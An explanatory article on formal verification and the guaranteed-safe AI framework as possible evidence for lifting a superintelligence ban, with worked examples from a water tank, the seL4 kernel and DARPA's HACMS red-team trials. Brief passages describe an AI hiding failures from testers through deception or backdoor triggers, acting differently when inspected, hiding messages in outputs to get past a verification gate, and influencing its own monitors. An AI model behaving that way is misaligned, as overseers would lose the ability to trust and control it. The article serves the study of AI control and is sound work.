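# Formal proofs and guaranteed-safe AI as evidence for lifting a ban on superintelligence

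## The condition for lifting a ban, and what a proof can say

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build one. Many scientists and public figures want governments to ban its development until there is good evidence that people can build it safely. One candidate for such evidence is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a machine or program behaves as its designers require. Engineers have used it for decades on microchips, operating systems and aircraft software. Nobody has used it on anything close to a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how much of the method would work on one.

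### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. Its signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and name two conditions for lifting it: a broad consensus among scientists that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong support from the public. The definition of superintelligence given above comes from the statement's preamble. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely, with "most" cognitive tasks in place of "essentially all". The statement has drawn at least 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Early signers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political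 opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

As of late November 2026, no country appears to have enacted a ban on superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

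The nearest thing to a law is an ordinance that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed 7–0 on 4 November 2026, prohibiting the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on 19 November (Askins 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). An override needs six of nine votes, and the council's next regular meeting is on 2 December. Even in force, the ordinance would not restrict development, which the Statement's signers want to stop. Its sponsor, Dave Rollo, also conceded in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that the city could not currently enforce it.

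These texts differ on how a ban would end. The Sanders–Casar bill has no provision for ending one. In June 2026 the Bloomington council adopted the City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a resolution asking for a moratorium until there is a "guarantee" that the technology aligns with human values. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, gives the November ordinance's threshold as scientific agreement that the technology is safe to 99.9999 percent certainty. That figure may be unreliable, because RedState also lists a 95 percent vote of the electorate, a requirement that Indiana Public Media reports the council had removed.

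The Statement asks for consensus, which can rest on any sort of evidence, but people easily turn this into a demand for proof. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, summarised the institute's poll as showing that two in three US adults oppose creating superintelligence until it is "proven" safe; the institute's wording was "scientific agreement". The policy writer Dean Ball objected mainly to "until proven safe". He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a flat "never", but could not see how research would go on under a ban with that clause. Simeon, another participant in the exchange, answered that one can prove safety before building. Zvi Mowshowitz, who records the dispute as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed the Statement but doubts that anyone can ever "prove" a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing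 the risk to an acceptable level.

Proof has an appeal that other evidence lacks, though. In Hardin's release, Bengio asks for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". A proof might establish that incapacity, but a record of good behaviour cannot, since it covers only what has happened so far. Anyone attempting such a proof will first have to define "harming". The Indiana law professor Fred Cate identified the same problem in Bloomington's ordinance. He likened the ordinance to a law against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know.

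### A tank that cannot overflow

A water tank can illustrate every part of a formal proof. The tank is 100 cm deep. Water enters through one pipe with a valve, and the town can draw water from the bottom at any time. Once a second, a small program called the controller reads a level sensor. It opens the valve if the reading is 90 cm or less and shuts it otherwise.

An engineer who wants to prove that this tank never overflows starts by writing down what "never overflows" means. That is the formal specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. With h(t) for the level in centimetres at second t, it is:

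h(t) ≤ 100 for every t.

Next comes the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. With q(t) for the water that comes in during one second and d(t) for the water that the town draws off, both in centimetres of depth, the model is:

h(t+1) = max(0, h(t) + q(t) − d(t))

together with four assumptions:

- While the valve is open, q(t) lies between 0 and 2. While it is shut, q(t) is 0.
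- d(t) is never negative, so no water comes back up the outlet.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 3 cm.
- At the start the tank holds between 0 and 95 cm.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, the level stays at or below 95 cm at every second, forever, so it meets the specification with 5 cm to spare.

The proof has two cases. Suppose the level is at most 95 cm now. If the valve is shut, nothing comes in, so a second later the level is still at most 95. If the valve is open, the reading was at most 90, so the true level is at most 93, and at most 2 cm come in, so the level is again at most 95. Since the tank starts at or below 95 and each step preserves the bound, the level never exceeds 95. A fact like this, true at the start and preserved at every step, is called an invariant.

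One person can check this on paper. Proofs about real software can take a great many steps, so people rely on a verifier, a program or method that establishes whether a system meets a specification relative to a world model. Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. After that, checking is routine, and a verifier can write out a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a simpler, independent program can check. For the tank, the certificate would contain the number 95 and the few inequalities above, and a checker would only have to redo the arithmetic. The town would not have to trust whoever found the proof or understand how they found it. This is a large part of why some researchers want to apply the method to AI, in designs known as guaranteed-safe AI that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier.

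The checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. It may still reject some true ones. For example, if the controller's cut-off moves from 90 cm to 95 cm, the tank still never overflows, because the level can reach at most 95 + 3 + 2 = 100 cm. A verifier that tried only the invariant "at most 95" would reject this design, and the town would lose a little storage. Engineers accept such needless refusals because an unsound checker could allow a flood.

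The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold in reality but that people assume without proving. For the tank, this list is longer than the proof itself. It includes the figure of 2 cm a second, the sensor's data sheet, a valve that shuts at once on command, the checker and the computer it runs on, and the assumption that the program in the control box is the one the engineer analysed.

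### Every case in the model

Suppose the engineer had skipped the proof and tested instead. She tries only three values each for the inflow, the town's demand and the sensor error, which gives 27 combinations for each second. A ten-second run then has 27 to the tenth power possible histories, about 206 trillion. At a million simulated runs a second, testing them all would take six and a half years, and it would still leave out every value between the three she chose and everything after the tenth second. The two-case proof covers all the possible histories, including the infinitely many in between, because it uses only the bounds that they all share.

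The difference shows up when something is slightly wrong. With the cut-off at 96 cm, the tank can overflow, but only if the level is already above 98 cm, the sensor reads more than 2 cm low, the pipe runs nearly full and hardly anyone is drawing water, all in the same second. These conditions might never coincide in years of ordinary running. Anyone attempting the proof would find the problem in the first minute, because the worst-case level is 96 + 3 + 2 = 101 cm.

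If three million test runs of a water tank in a row end without an overflow, an engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one run in a million would overflow, provided she drew the runs at random from the conditions the tank will really meet. That assumption is reasonable for a water tank. But nobody knows how to draw such a sample for a system that is better than its testers at finding unusual situations and that changes its surroundings as it acts, and such a system might end up in the rare situations that tests miss. A proof needs no sample and covers even rare situations, as long as its model includes them.

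Proofs can also establish probabilities. Suppose the sensor's maker promises only that the error exceeds 3 cm at most once in a billion readings. At one reading per second, a year has about 31.5 million readings, so the chance of at least one bad reading in a year is at most 3.2 percent. The theorem then states that the tank does not overflow this year with probability at least 96.8 percent, and its proof is as rigorous as before. To reach RedState's figure of 99.9999 percent by the same argument, the maker would have to promise fewer than one bad reading in about 31 trillion. Confirming that by testing would take something like three million years of faultless readings, added up across all the sensors tested. The 99.9999 percent therefore depends on the sensor's error rate, which is part of the trusted base and has to be measured.

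### Three ways for a proved tank to do harm

Suppose the proof is correct and the checker is sound, but a chemical leaks into the water supply. The controller keeps filling the tank with contaminated water, never above 95 cm, and people fall ill. The theorem still holds because the specification covered only depth. The difference between what the formal specification forbids and what would really be harmful is the specification gap. The engineer can narrow it by adding a limit for the chemical, which requires a sensor for it and a model of how it spreads. She can do the same for other chemicals, but someone has to think of each one. The specification can also leave out the tank's purpose. A controller that keeps the valve shut forever satisfies "never overflows" but leaves the town without water.

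In another town the specification is fine, but a forgotten pipe from the roof gutters also empties into the tank, adding 1 cm a second in heavy rain. The level reaches 95, the controller shuts the valve as designed, and six seconds later, if nobody is drawing water, the level passes 100. The world model omits the pipe, and this difference between the model and the world is called the model gap. Rechecking the proof would not have revealed the pipe, because the proof starts from an equation that leaves it out. If the engineer adds the pipe to the model, the verifier will correctly reject the controller, but she first has to learn about the pipe some other way, such as by inspecting the building. The theorem gives no assurance about anything outside its model.

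The last failure involves two tanks, each with a correct proof, no roof pipe and clean water. Both empty into one drain under the floor, which can carry 50 litres a second. Each tank releases 30 litres a second when workers flush it for cleaning. If they flush both at once, 10 litres a second come up through the floor, even though the water level in each tank only falls, as its theorem allows. This is the composition gap: each part provably meets its specification, but the whole is unsafe. If the full drain also pushes water from one tank back up into the other, d(t) becomes negative there, which breaks an assumption of that tank's proof. The repair is a rule that only one drain valve may be open at a time, along with a new theorem, covering both tanks together, that at most 30 litres a second enter the drain.

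Every case below, from an operating-system kernel to AI agents behind a proved boundary, raises three questions: whether the specification captures the real harm, whether the model matches the world, and whether proofs about the parts add up to a safe whole. People have to argue about the first, and they can be wrong or disagree. The second requires measuring the world repeatedly, because it changes. The third is the most mathematical, and a verifier can help with it, but only after someone has drawn the boundary of the whole and put everything that interacts inside it. That boundary is a building for a tank, but for a system that outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task, it is hard to name anything that could safely be left outside.

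## The guaranteed-safe AI framework

In May 2024 seventeen researchers proposed holding AI systems to the kind of standard that the engineer met for her water tank. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of designs that several of them had been developing separately. The co-authors include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Statement on Superintelligence. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two other co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, explained how they expect the pieces of the framework to fit together.

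### The definition in symbols

The definition starts from a policy, written π, which is a rule that gives the AI system's action in each situation. Write S for the set of states that the surroundings can be in and A for the set of actions open to the system. The world model is then a function:

W : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(S))

Δ(S) is the set of all probability distributions over states, and 𝒫 means "a set of". Given a state and an action, the world model therefore returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.

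The specification scores the policy inside that model:

φ(π, W) ∈ [0, 1]

Whoever writes φ decides what the score means. It can be the probability of some harm, or simply 1 for "never unsafe" and 0 for everything else. The verifier computes φ(π, W) or, where the exact value is too hard to find, proves a bound on it. The system passes if

φ(π, W) ∈ T,

where T is a set of permitted scores that people fix beforehand.

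The water tank fits this definition. Its world model returns one possible next level for each combination of inflow and demand the assumptions allow, its specification gives a score of 1 if no allowed sequence takes the water above 100 cm, and T contains only the number 1.

W returns a set of distributions instead of a single one because there are two kinds of uncertainty. Someone rolling a fair die knows the odds but not the result, while someone rolling a die that may be loaded doesn't know the odds either, so the honest description is a set of possible odds. Ammann wants the framework to handle both kinds, since she doubts that anyone will get a model of a complex domain exactly right. She thinks the best people can do is be open about the uncertainty and err on the side of caution.

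### Ten actions and a limit

Suppose a world model puts the chance that any single action causes harm between 0.0001 and 0.0004, whatever state the system is in. The score is the highest probability of harm, over ten actions, that the model allows. The verifier therefore takes the worst value each time:

1 − (1 − 0.0004)¹⁰ ≈ 0.004

If the permitted limit is 0.005, the system passes. If it is 0.002, the system fails.

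A system can fail even though its true risk is within the limit. If the true chance of harm is 0.0001 per action, ten actions carry a risk of about 0.001, which is below the limit of 0.002. The people who set the limit could get the system to pass by measuring the chance of harm more carefully, until they can justify an upper value of 0.0002, or by allowing only five actions.

The calculation holds even if the ten actions are not independent, but it requires the ceiling of 0.0004 to hold in every state the system can reach. An average of 0.0004 over ordinary states is not enough, because a system that chooses its own actions can steer into unusual ones. The ceiling also has to fall as the system takes more actions. Under a daily limit of 1 percent, an AI that takes a million actions a day needs a proved ceiling of about one in a hundred million per action.

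Widening the range is always safe, but a wide enough range is useless. Ammann gives the example of a toxicity model so crude that it always returns "uncertain", which means nobody may synthesise anything.

### The three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much confidence each would give if it worked, and they do not require any component to be perfect.

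The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the system's assumptions about the world are implicit in its training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2, machine learning produces a distribution over possible cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to theories scientists already accept. (Bengio is working on a learned model of this kind.) At level 3, human experts fully audit the cause-and-effect models. At level 4, a proof shows that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

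Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete formal account of everything humans might want in every context). Higher levels generally rely less on a trained system to judge what is harmful and more on explicit rules. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. The low levels are increasingly systematic kinds of testing. Higher levels use procedures that estimate the probability of harm and provably approach the right answer as they run, and formal proofs are near the top.

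A formal proof of a bound on the probability counts as a guarantee. So does a procedure that computes the bound, if its rate of convergence is known. Without a known rate, nobody could tell how far off today's estimate is. Testing does not count, however thorough it is. Level 0 on the scale for world models or specifications also rules out a guarantee, because the verifier then has nothing to check against.

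The levels a superhuman system could reach on the three scales depend less on its intelligence than on its output. If it produces only computer programs, and the specification is that a program never reads another user's files, a verifier can check each program as it would any other, and the guarantee can come close to the top of all three. Ammann thinks level 4 may be feasible for pieces of hardware, such as tamper-proof chips.

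The prospects are much worse for a system that trades, hires, persuades and does research as it sees fit. Level 5 doesn't help, because whether such actions cause harm depends on facts about this particular world. Level 4 would need proofs linking physics to human behaviour. Level 3 would need experts to audit a model of everything the system might do, even though it outperforms them in their own fields. That leaves levels 1 and 2, where people rely on a learned model they cannot fully read, and the verifier's proof would be only as good as that model.

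The online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* centered on this difficulty. One critic argued that the world model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks. Suppose the AI writes software that may contain a zero-day, a security hole unknown to anyone else. If the world model can't distinguish such code from harmless code, the check must reject all of it, but the check is useful only if it can tell them apart. The critic also doubted that anyone could prove much about a simulation that takes too much compute even to run on many inputs.

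A defender of the paper replied that the model needs to predict only what the specification mentions. Cryptographers prove properties of a protocol without modelling the people who use it, and engineers prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake without modelling the climate. A rule such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" may need only a modest model. The critic answered that the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else, so predicting them is as hard as predicting the world.

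The defender and the critic were probably thinking of different specifications. The defender's best examples are rules about the system's own boundary (what it may copy, which channel it may use, which sensor it must leave alone), and a small model can be enough for these. But an AI that never communicates outside its approved channel can still do great harm through what it sends on that channel. To rule that out, the specification has to cover effects on people, and then the critic's objection applies. The defender suggested one middle case, a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a drug designed by an AI is harmful to swallow. This model could leave out economics and politics, but it would have to cover one subject in great depth, and nobody has built it yet.

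Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is "extremely skeptical" that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and points out that engineers have known its practical limits for decades. In a reply under the essay, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, agreed with most of the details but drew a different conclusion because he expects much stronger adversaries within a decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would certainly help with the verifier, but it would help less with the world model, because somebody still has to find out about physical details such as the pipe from the roof gutters.

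### Checking the output and leaving the AI alone

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose inner workings even their makers understand poorly, but the framework does not require anyone to understand them. Ammann describes the world model, specification and verifier as together forming a gate. The AI proposes an action or a whole policy, which takes effect only if the verifier confirms that the chance of harm is below the threshold.

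This component is the gatekeeper. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes it as standing between human users and a potentially dangerous system and "only letting provably safe actions through". According to the entry, this approach avoids the need to make the AI report truthfully what it knows, but someone has to decide which things and categories the formal description of the world contains.

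Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, worked through the example of a self-driving car. A neural network takes in eight camera views and a destination and puts out steering and braking commands. A separate model based on Newtonian mechanics predicts where the car and the objects around it will be. The specification limits sudden changes in speed, such as those in a collision. The verifier runs each command through the model before the car obeys it, and if the result breaks a limit, the car slows down or pulls over. (A guarantee would require the verifier to cover every outcome the model allows, since a single simulated run is only a test.) The check doesn't depend on the inside of the network, so an engineer could replace the network and keep the same verifier.

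Ammann sees an economic advantage in being able to reuse a world model and a specification and improve them over the years, whereas developers have to repeat their tests whenever they train a new AI. The AI can also help with its own proof, since a simple program can check the certificate.

The gate resembles AI boxing, the old idea of confining a powerful AI, for example by letting it only answer questions. Ammann thinks boxing does not help much, because an AI that talks to people can persuade them to act for it. The gate is meant to restrict what an AI's output can do, however that output leaves the box. This works only if the output has a defined meaning in the world model, as a braking command does. A paragraph of advice has no such meaning unless the model includes how readers will react to it.

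Even technical outputs can carry information that the world model leaves out. An AI that designs a bridge could hide a message in the arrangement of the bolts, and the design would still provably bear its load. Ammann therefore says the framework is not a way to get a verifiably safe chatbot. Goldhaber would say "not yet", and hopes to begin with physical infrastructure and software and expand as modelling gets easier.

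A gate's world model can also contain the same mistakes as the AI. When Labenz raised this, Goldhaber agreed that some overlap is likely if both come from the same body of human knowledge. But he said people can read and audit the separate world model, which they cannot do with the neural network's own picture of the world. An audit can catch some of these errors, but not those that the auditors share.

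Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher at Anthropic, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework has only moved the problem "around a bit". He would still need to be convinced that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound, and he would prefer that people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He is right that the framework moves the problem. For the tank this was a good trade, because measuring how fast water comes through a pipe is easier than watching for every way a tank might overflow. It is probably a good trade for the car too. When the world model has to include human society, it is hard to tell whether the new problem is easier than the old one.

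### When the model turns out to be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues expect protections beyond a proof made before deployment. Ammann describes one in which people or programs keep comparing what happens with what the model allowed. If the two start to diverge, control passes to a backup system that is less useful but easier to trust. Developers can also limit how long each verified plan runs before it needs a new proof.

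The tank shows how much this can do about the model gap. According to the proof, the water never rises above 95 cm, and the sensor is assumed to be off by at most 3 cm, so a reading above 98 means that some assumption is false. If the forgotten gutter pipe starts adding 1 cm a second when the water is at 95 cm and nobody is drawing any, the tank is full after five seconds. An accurate sensor passes 98 after three, which leaves at most two seconds to open an emergency drain. A sensor that reads 3 cm too low, which the assumptions permit, still shows 97 when the tank is full, so the alarm comes only after the tank overflows. The engineer can fix this with a second sensor or a taller tank, but she has to add either one before she knows which assumption will fail.

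An AI more capable than its overseers is harder to monitor because it might affect what the monitor observes. Some harms are also irreversible by the time anyone can measure them.

Time limits have a similar weakness. A verifier could correctly prove that a car will hit nothing in the next two seconds, even though the car will hit a wall in three and can no longer avoid it. The usual remedy in control engineering is to require that each plan be safe for its whole duration and end in a state from which the backup can keep everyone safe. For a car, that means always being able to stop. For an AI that runs a company or a laboratory, people would first have to work out what stopping safely means.

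Cutting a task into short pieces does not reduce the total risk either. In the earlier example, two batches of five actions each meet the limit of 0.002, but together they carry a risk of about 0.004. The break between batches helps only if someone uses it to check the model against what has happened and can call off the second batch.

### The argument from the limits of testing

In the paper's abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues set out to show that their approach is necessary for AI safety and that the main alternatives, chiefly the current practice of training an AI and then testing it, are inadequate.

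Ammann gives two reasons why testing cannot be exhaustive. First, an AI might hide its failures from testers, either because it is deceptive or because someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. If the trigger is a particular ten-digit number, a million tests with random ten-digit numbers have one chance in ten thousand of hitting it. Second, a powerful AI, unlike the water tank, would soon change the conditions in which people had tested it, so the tests would no longer be a representative sample.

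Labenz made the case for relying on good character. He had tried to persuade Claude 3, Anthropic's AI model, to write a script for a cyberattack in a supposedly good cause, and it kept refusing, even when it admitted that it could not fully justify the refusal. He wondered whether such a system might be more ethical in practice than any rules people could write down. Ammann welcomed that behaviour in a chatbot, but said it was the wrong sort of evidence for an AI that helps to control a dam or a nuclear plant, because it doesn't quantify the risk or give any reason to expect the same behaviour in an unprecedented situation.

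Her model for something better is civil engineering. By her account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but engineers can now state that a given bridge under a given load has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing. Those engineers still test their steel, though, and a bridge does not behave differently when it is inspected, as an AI might. The history of bridges is a good reason to want such numbers for AI, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can get them.

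The argument against relying on tests alone seems sound, at least for systems that might recognise a test, but it doesn't show that the framework is necessary, let alone sufficient. Ammann's own claim was more cautious than the abstract's. She called a model-based approach one of the ways to reach quantitative guarantees and added, "I'm not sure it's the only way". She and Goldhaber want it to be part of a portfolio, with ordinary testing ready in case dangerous systems arrive soon, and continuing in addition to the proofs if those systems arrive later. Some testing is needed in any case to measure the 0.0004.

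### What a certificate settles between rivals

Dalrymple and colleagues also claim that parties that do not trust one another could coordinate by exchanging proof certificates, since each party can check a certificate on its own computer with a checker it chooses. Ammann points to the International Space Station, where countries on poor terms carried out much of their research separately and shared what they needed to keep the station safe and make its parts fit together.

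If one government sends a rival the certificate from the ten-action example, the rival can establish beyond reasonable doubt that, in this model, this policy carries a risk of at most 0.004. It need not trust the sender's engineers or know how they trained the AI. This is an advantage over a report of successful tests, which would leave the rival wondering which tests the sender had left out.

The recipient may still think that the sender's model is wrong. If its own scientists put the upper value at 0.0008 per action, ten actions carry a risk of about 0.008, over the limit of 0.005. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but not on this number, which they might be able to settle by measuring. If they cannot, they can merge their estimates into one range, from 0.0001 to 0.0008, and accept only systems that pass for the whole of it. The definition allows this because W returns a set. Neither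 side then has to accept the other's model. But a government that wanted to block every system could insist on including an absurdly pessimistic estimate, so they would need rules about whose estimates count.

Mathematics is even less help in choosing the specification and the limit. The certificate might bound the risk of a blackout when the neighbour is worried about espionage. An AI's builder may accept a risk of 0.005 because it collects most of the benefit, while others share the danger. Ammann and Goldhaber regard these as political choices and credit the framework with opening them to public debate. At present, Ammann says, a research team may simply decide that a system is safe enough.

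Two further doubts concern matters outside the proof. First, the recipient has to know that the system running is the one in the certificate and that its outputs pass through the gate, which requires access to the sender's computers. The sender may refuse, and may not want to share the world model either, since an accurate model of a country's power grid is also a guide to attacking it. Second, a certificate covers only one system. The partners in the space station could inspect the same station, but a government that shows its rival a provably safe AI may have an uncertified one elsewhere.

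## A verified operating-system kernel and the helicopter that ran it

seL4, an operating-system kernel, has the strongest field record for formal proof. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can let one program read or overwrite anything on the machine. The kernels of everyday computers have millions of lines of code. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers kept only what has to run with full privileges, such as sharing out memory and passing messages between programs, and moved everything else, including the software that drives cameras and network cards, into separate programs. That left 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the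 C code always follows its formal specification.

### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel, all written in or translated into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program for building and checking proofs. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code.

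The scheduler, which picks the program that runs next, shows how the two specifications and the C code differ. The abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick any program that is ready to run, or else the idle program, which does nothing. The executable specification has the kernel go through the waiting programs from highest to lowest priority and run the first one that is ready. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

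Suppose programs 1, 2 and 3 are ready and program 2 has the highest priority. The abstract specification permits four outcomes (1, 2, 3 or idle), and the executable one permits only program 2. The executable specification therefore allows nothing that the abstract one forbids, a relation logicians call refinement. If a bug made the C code choose program 7, which is still waiting for a message, that choice would match no permitted outcome and the proof would fail.

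To establish refinement for every operation at once, the team defined a relation R that links each state s of the more detailed description to the states σ of the looser one that it represents. They then proved, for every possible step:

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is some σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

The match between the two descriptions is thus an invariant, like the water tank's 95 cm. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. To do this, they had to prove more than 150 invariants about the kernel's data, which took 80 percent of the effort in the first stage.

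In the model, programs running on the kernel can do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers both buggy and malicious programs. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request.

Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. The scheduler illustrates the problem. A kernel that always chose the idle program would satisfy the abstract specification but never run any other program, much like the controller that keeps the tank's valve shut. The executable specification rules this out, but only because somebody wrote that requirement into it.

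Later proofs narrowed this specification gap by stating properties that a user would recognise. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brought them together. One proof shows that a program can change only the data that the access policy lets it change. Another shows that, in a suitable configuration, a program can learn nothing about another program without permission. The team also produced a largely automatic proof that the kernel's machine code does what its C code does.

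### What the team took on trust

The 2009 proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and verifying it took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects can reuse.

Before verification of the kernel's C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

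In their 2009 proof, Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the compiler (which translates C into machine code), the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches (small, fast stores for recently used data) and the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified; the rest is start-up code. The team's 2013 proof about the machine code removed the need to trust the compiler, but the other assumptions remained. The team relied on ordinary testing for the code that clears the caches. They did not need to trust all of Isabelle, because it can produce a certificate that a small, separate program can check.

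### Six weeks with the source code

The American military research agency DARPA tested the kernel in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the programme's managers, describes two of its aircraft: a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked both. They had six weeks at a time, all the documents and all the source code, but no physical access to the aircraft. Everybody assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

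Before any changes, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and flew it themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

In the first phase the engineers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, in languages that rule out whole classes of memory error. They proved that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every genuine message that reaches it will eventually get through to the motors. The proof doesn't guarantee how soon, and jamming can stop a message from arriving at all. The red team spent six weeks trying to break in and failed.

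The second phase introduced seL4. The aircraft now had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communications and flight plans. On the mission computer, seL4 kept the security-critical code in a separate compartment from an ordinary copy of Linux, which ran a camera program to imitate the unverified software that most real aircraft carry. This time the engineers gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The hackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

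In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls. Rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer in flight and took over some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely. By then the helicopter also had a verified geofence, a small monitor that overrides all other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a set area.

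People who ran the programme or built the kernel wrote both accounts. But the conditions were harsh, and their decision to let a pilot sit in the aircraft gives their claims some support.

### What nobody proved about the helicopter

Most of the software on the mission computer had no proof that it did the right thing. The isolation that seL4 provides made up for much of this, as Klein and colleagues explain for a simplified version of the helicopter's design:

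| Part of the mission computer | What the engineers could say for it |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The code meets its specification and keeps the parts isolated |
| Communications, encryption and mission planning | The language prevents crashes and memory errors; no proof that the functions are correct |
| Network software | Ordinary C, carefully written |
| Camera and Wi-Fi | Standard Linux, which the engineers expected to have security holes |

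No theorem covers the whole helicopter. The informal argument that only authorised commands reach the flight computer is roughly that the encryption component is the only one connected to the flight computer, seL4 enforces that arrangement, and the encryption component forwards only commands it has authenticated. The kernel's isolation theorem supports the second step, but nobody had proved the third. The proofs also left a gap in the system's set-up. A system of this size has tens of thousands of individual permissions, and one wrong entry could open a path between compartments. The team wrote software that generates these permissions along with a proof that they match the design, but the proof about the program that installs them at start-up covered only a model of that program.

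Engineers left so much unproved because proofs take so much work. Not counting the reusable tools, the seL4 proof took eleven person-years for 7,500 lines of code, or about 700 lines per person-year. At that rate, ten million lines, fewer than in the Linux kernel, would take nearly 15,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because a new feature has to preserve the invariants of the old ones. When Klein and colleagues added a faster way to answer messages, they changed less than 5 percent of the code, but the proof took another person-year. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British programme, Ammann cites HACMS as showing what is possible in principle and expects AI tools to reduce the work of proof.

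This kind of security also has a limit that more proof would not remove. Klein and colleagues say it works where the compartment design is enough to enforce the desired property. An attacker who controls the camera compartment can still send the mission planner false data through the permitted channel, and the planner has to detect the false data.

### Where verified systems broke

Other verified software has failed in use, and the places where it failed form a pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, found by reading and testing the code. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network, for instance to keep copies of a database in agreement when one machine fails. Some of the bugs crashed servers, returned wrong results to users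 or invalidated the proved guarantees.

Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, objected that the number of bugs alone was misleading and quoted Fonseca and colleagues' paper on where the bugs were. They were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a proved program to its operating system and network. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking specifically for them.

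*Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives an example of how a specification can be too weak. A computer that gets no reply usually sends its request again. If the specification doesn't require the system to carry out each request at most once, a system that makes the same bank transfer twice still meets it.

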